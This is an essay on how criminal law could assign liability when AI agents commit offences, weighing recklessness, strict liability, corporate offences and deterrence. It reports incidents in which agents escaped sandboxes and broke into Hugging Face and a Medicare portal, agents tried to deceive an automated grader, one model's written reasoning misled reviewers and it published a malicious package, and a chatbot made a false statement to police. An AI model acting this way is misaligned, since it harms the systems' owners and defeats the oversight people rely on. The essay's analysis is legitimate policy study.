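| Arizona's attorney general | Confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies on 18 November | Criminal charges under state law |

Only Arizona's investigation is criminal. It concerns what the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* says that she would not name the banks or the other companies, and that an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. The published facts do not show whether she suspects the companies themselves or customers who used their models.

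Hawley's inquiry may be the most useful one for a criminal case over the Hugging Face incident, because he is asking what OpenAI knew. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. He cited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, but it did not cover what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own report is better evidence for his claim, because it describes tests continuing after warnings in May and June. These warnings could support a claim that the company ignored a known risk, but they don't show that anyone wanted or expected an attack on Hugging Face.

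### What a prosecutor would have to prove against each candidate

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by a machine that acts in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that commit crimes, including by hiring people online to do physical jobs. The table lists the possible defendants in such a case.

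| Candidate | What the prosecutor must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | That it is a legal person with a guilty mind | The law treats it as property |
| Operator | That the operator intended the offence, or had whatever lesser mental element the offence requires | The instruction may have been lawful |
| Developer | That people at the company intended the offence or meant to help somebody commit it | The model has many lawful uses, and the company may not have foreseen the act |
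| Hired helper | That the helper knew enough about the purpose of the job | Each job may look ordinary |

Punishing the agent would achieve little even if the law allowed it. A court could order a developer to delete a model, but the loss would fall on the developer. Krook finds the idea of holding agents responsible for their own crimes unsatisfying for practical reasons.

In one of Krook's three scenarios, an agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal. OpenAI's agent, for example, broke into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a commercial case in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several others that copy protected material on a huge scale. Such a general request doesn't show whether the user wanted, or even expected, the copying.

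The operator's legal position changes if she finds out while the agent is still working. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man in England fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. Britain's highest court upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire by accident but then knowingly let it spread. An operator who reads that her agent is inside a stranger's database and lets it continue might face a similar argument. OpenAI says it first learned that its agents had entered Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so this reasoning would not apply to that break-in.

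Another of Krook's scenarios involves an anonymous user whose intention is unknown. A transcript might show the user's instructions but not who wrote them, particularly if the user paid with a stolen key. If the user openly asked for a burglary, investigators have good evidence of intent but nobody to charge. If the user only asked for a security test of a particular server, investigators may need to identify the user before they can tell whether the request was criminal, since the server's owner could have written the same words. If the user ran an open-weight model on private hardware, investigators may have neither the name nor the instructions.

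In the remaining scenario, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people who don't know what they are helping with. Suppose one person photographs the back door of a warehouse, another delivers a ladder and a third drives a van. Under the innocent agent principle, if somebody uses an unwitting person to commit a crime, the law can treat him as having committed it himself. The user is therefore guilty if investigators can trace the crime to him. The driver is innocent if he thought he was moving furniture, but he may not be if he worked out the truth and drove anyway.

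If the agents came up with the burglary themselves while pursuing a lawful goal, no one at the top of the chain is guilty. English law can convict a person who encourages or assists a crime as though they had committed it, and a few approving words may be enough. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot told him that his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II was "very wise". A human friend who said the same thing to encourage him could have been prosecuted, but the law had no way to charge the chatbot. Chail at least knew what he was doing, whereas the people who delivered the ladder and photographed the door would not know they were helping with a burglary.

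It is unclear how soon this will matter. Krook points to RentAHuman, a platform on which agents can hire people, where one agent asked for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. Some users call the platform a scam. RentAHuman shows that the arrangement is technically possible, but it doesn't show that agents can organise a burglary.

Charging a developer raises different problems. A US company can commit a federal crime through an employee who acts within her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so the prosecutor has to find a human employee who had the mental state the crime requires. That may be difficult at OpenAI, where different people knew about different warnings.

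In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own. A prosecutor could use that approach to argue that OpenAI as a whole understood its agents' behaviour before it resumed testing on 7 July. But other courts have been wary of the approach, and combining employees' knowledge cannot establish an intention that none of them had.

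The developer is less directly involved when a customer commits the crime. Anthropic knows that some customers will misuse Claude, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did, but that general knowledge does not mean it intends to help them. Patel's remark about lawful creators fits this situation much better than the July intrusions.

### Lowering the mental element

The most direct reform would make recklessness enough for criminal liability. A reckless person knows about a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Jack Nelson, security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, compares developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Under such a law, the warnings of May and June would become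 central evidence against OpenAI.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight. OpenAI's responders saw signs of hacking in a test that told agents to hack, and a jury would judge their decision knowing how it ended. A negligence offence might also discourage useful testing. AISI gave agents internet access in July and ran its hacking exercise without a dedicated monitor, so the officials who uncovered dangerous behaviour might themselves have risked prosecution. Legislators could protect researchers who meet agreed containment standards, but the offence would still be harder to defend, because criminal law mostly punishes carelessness only when it causes serious harm, such as death.

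Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators on 30 September to consider it where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley described the general idea as "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm's version would probably have covered none of the summer's known intrusions, since they injured nobody and did no known damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley's broader principle could cover them, but it describes compensation, and Hugging Face did not want to sue.

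Krook would go further and apply strict liability to users and hired helpers for risks that are common knowledge. This would give people a reason to be careful about what they delegate and what jobs they accept, but it would fall hardest on those who know the least. A courier who earns a few dollars for delivering a ladder can't investigate the buyer, and the user of a shopping agent can't inspect the model. What counts as common knowledge also changes over time. After a year of publicity about agents breaking into websites, a court might decide that every user should have expected it. Krook's proposal to punish people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards is easier to justify because it covers only deliberate wrongdoing.

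### Making companies answer for their precautions

Some proposals would make the company as a whole liable, so that a prosecutor need not find one guilty employee. The UK already does this for fraud. Since September 2025, a large organisation there has committed an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A similar law on AI agents would let a developer defend itself with records of its monitoring, its drills and the decisions it took after an alarm. But the UK offence still requires a person to have acted dishonestly. For AI agents, legislators would have to define the harmful act without relying on anyone's state of mind, which is easy for a break-in but difficult for a false statement like the one Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

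Fines are also an uncertain way to punish a company. If a fine is smaller than the profit from moving quickly, shareholders may treat it as a cost of doing business. A very large fine may hurt employees and customers who had no part in the decision. A court order to change how the company tests its models, like the one California is seeking, may do more than a fine to prevent a repeat.

An endangerment offence would punish running agents dangerously whether or not anybody was harmed, as drink-driving laws do for driving. A prosecutor might have to prove only that a company ran agents capable of hacking without the required isolation or monitoring, or without staff who could stop the test. The prosecutor would not have to link a particular agent to a particular break-in, so the offence could still be prosecuted where logs were incomplete. Inspectors could also discover the offence before an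 attack.

The difficulty then becomes specifying the required safeguards. OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes, so the company would have complied with a law that simply required a sandbox. If the law required an "adequate" sandbox, companies might not know in advance what was legal. Legislators could use the practices that US agencies published in October as a first draft, but would have to decide which ones a small developer could reasonably follow.

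### Inferring culpability from the agent

Mukherjee and Chang would keep liability with humans but change the evidence for it. Their method, Operational Agency, treats an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a sign of how much care people took. A second tool, the Operational Agency Graph, maps how the choices of developers, operators, users and AI systems led to the harm, so that a court can divide responsibility for it.

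A court applying the method to the Hugging Face intrusion would look at OpenAI's decision to train a model to be highly persistent. Under foresight, it might consider one agent's written statement that its permission did not extend to Hugging Face's systems. Under safety design, it could consider the missing cyber classifiers and the shared server through which the agents escaped. A developer whose design was careful could use the same analysis in its defence.

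In a criminal case, the method is weakest where it infers the developer's state of mind from the agent's behavior. An agent that plans a break-in carefully may show that the developer built a capable planner, but it doesn't show that the developer wanted the break-in, which a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate their method with cases from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, where the law often requires a less culpable state of mind or none at all. An agent's apparent foresight is also hard to measure, because its written reasoning can mislead, as Mythos 5's did in AISI's replays. The method would be safer for judging recklessness, since a developer's safety design is direct evidence of what the developer did about a known risk.

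### Deterring the agent itself

In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn*, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) don't look for a guilty mind in the hardest cases, such as when an advanced trading agent manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They think nobody deserves punishment for the manipulation, but society still wants to prevent it. They argue that an agent that weighs gains against losses can respond to a penalty even though it can't be guilty of anything. They therefore propose a system of deterrence outside criminal law, in which the agent counts sanctions as losses.

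Suppose a trading agent's expected gain from manipulating a market is 100. If its chance of being caught is 20%, a penalty of more than 500 makes honest trading the better choice. Such a penalty could deter manipulation by a program that explicitly calculates profit, as long as its designer includes the penalty in the calculation.

Language-model agents are a less promising case, because nobody writes down the quantity they maximise, and a fine will not deter an agent unless its training has taught it to avoid fines. Many agents in the July test wrongly believed that an automated grader would examine how they had obtained their answers, and they responded by studying how to deceive it. A penalty that depends on detection may therefore teach an agent to avoid detection. The developer, who chooses the training, also needs a reason to include the penalty, which again raises the question of human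 liability.

### Why better detection adds little deterrence

For a person or company that might be punished, the chance of punishment depends on three things. Somebody must detect the act, trace it to the person or company responsible, and establish liability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators detect 60% of such acts, attribute half of those they detect, and establish liability for a tenth of those they attribute. The overall chance is

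0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03.

| Change | Detection | Attribution | Liability | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Perfect attribution | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Liability raised to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Suppose a developer can save $1 million by skimping on containment, and the penalty is $10 million. At the starting point, the expected penalty is $300,000, so skimping pays. Perfect detection raises the expected penalty to only $500,000, so skimping still pays. Raising the chance of liability to one half instead increases the expected penalty to $1.5 million, which is more than the developer saves. Better detection helps so little here because detection was already fairly likely, and improving it cannot make up for a missing mental element.

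In practice, the three chances depend on one another. A developer that monitors its agents closely creates records of what it knew, which may help a prosecutor. If ignorance protects a company, monitoring increases its legal risk. US courts limit this incentive by treating a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule does not cover a company that never suspected anything because it never looked. A legal duty to monitor would close this gap, as would an offence that allowed careful monitoring as a defence.

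The calculation also leaves out losses a company can suffer without a court ruling. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped using the persistent model and began an expensive search of its records, although nobody had found the company liable. A well-known company may fear bad publicity more than a fine of $2,500 per violation. An anonymous criminal running an open-weight model has no reputation to protect and no regulator to satisfy, so the chance of punishment matters much more in that case.

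Detection can also prevent harm without deterring anyone. In the example, investigators detect 60 of every 100 acts but establish liability for only three. If detection comes early enough, somebody could stop all 60. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts without a conviction, and PyPI's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, though 15 systems had run it by then.
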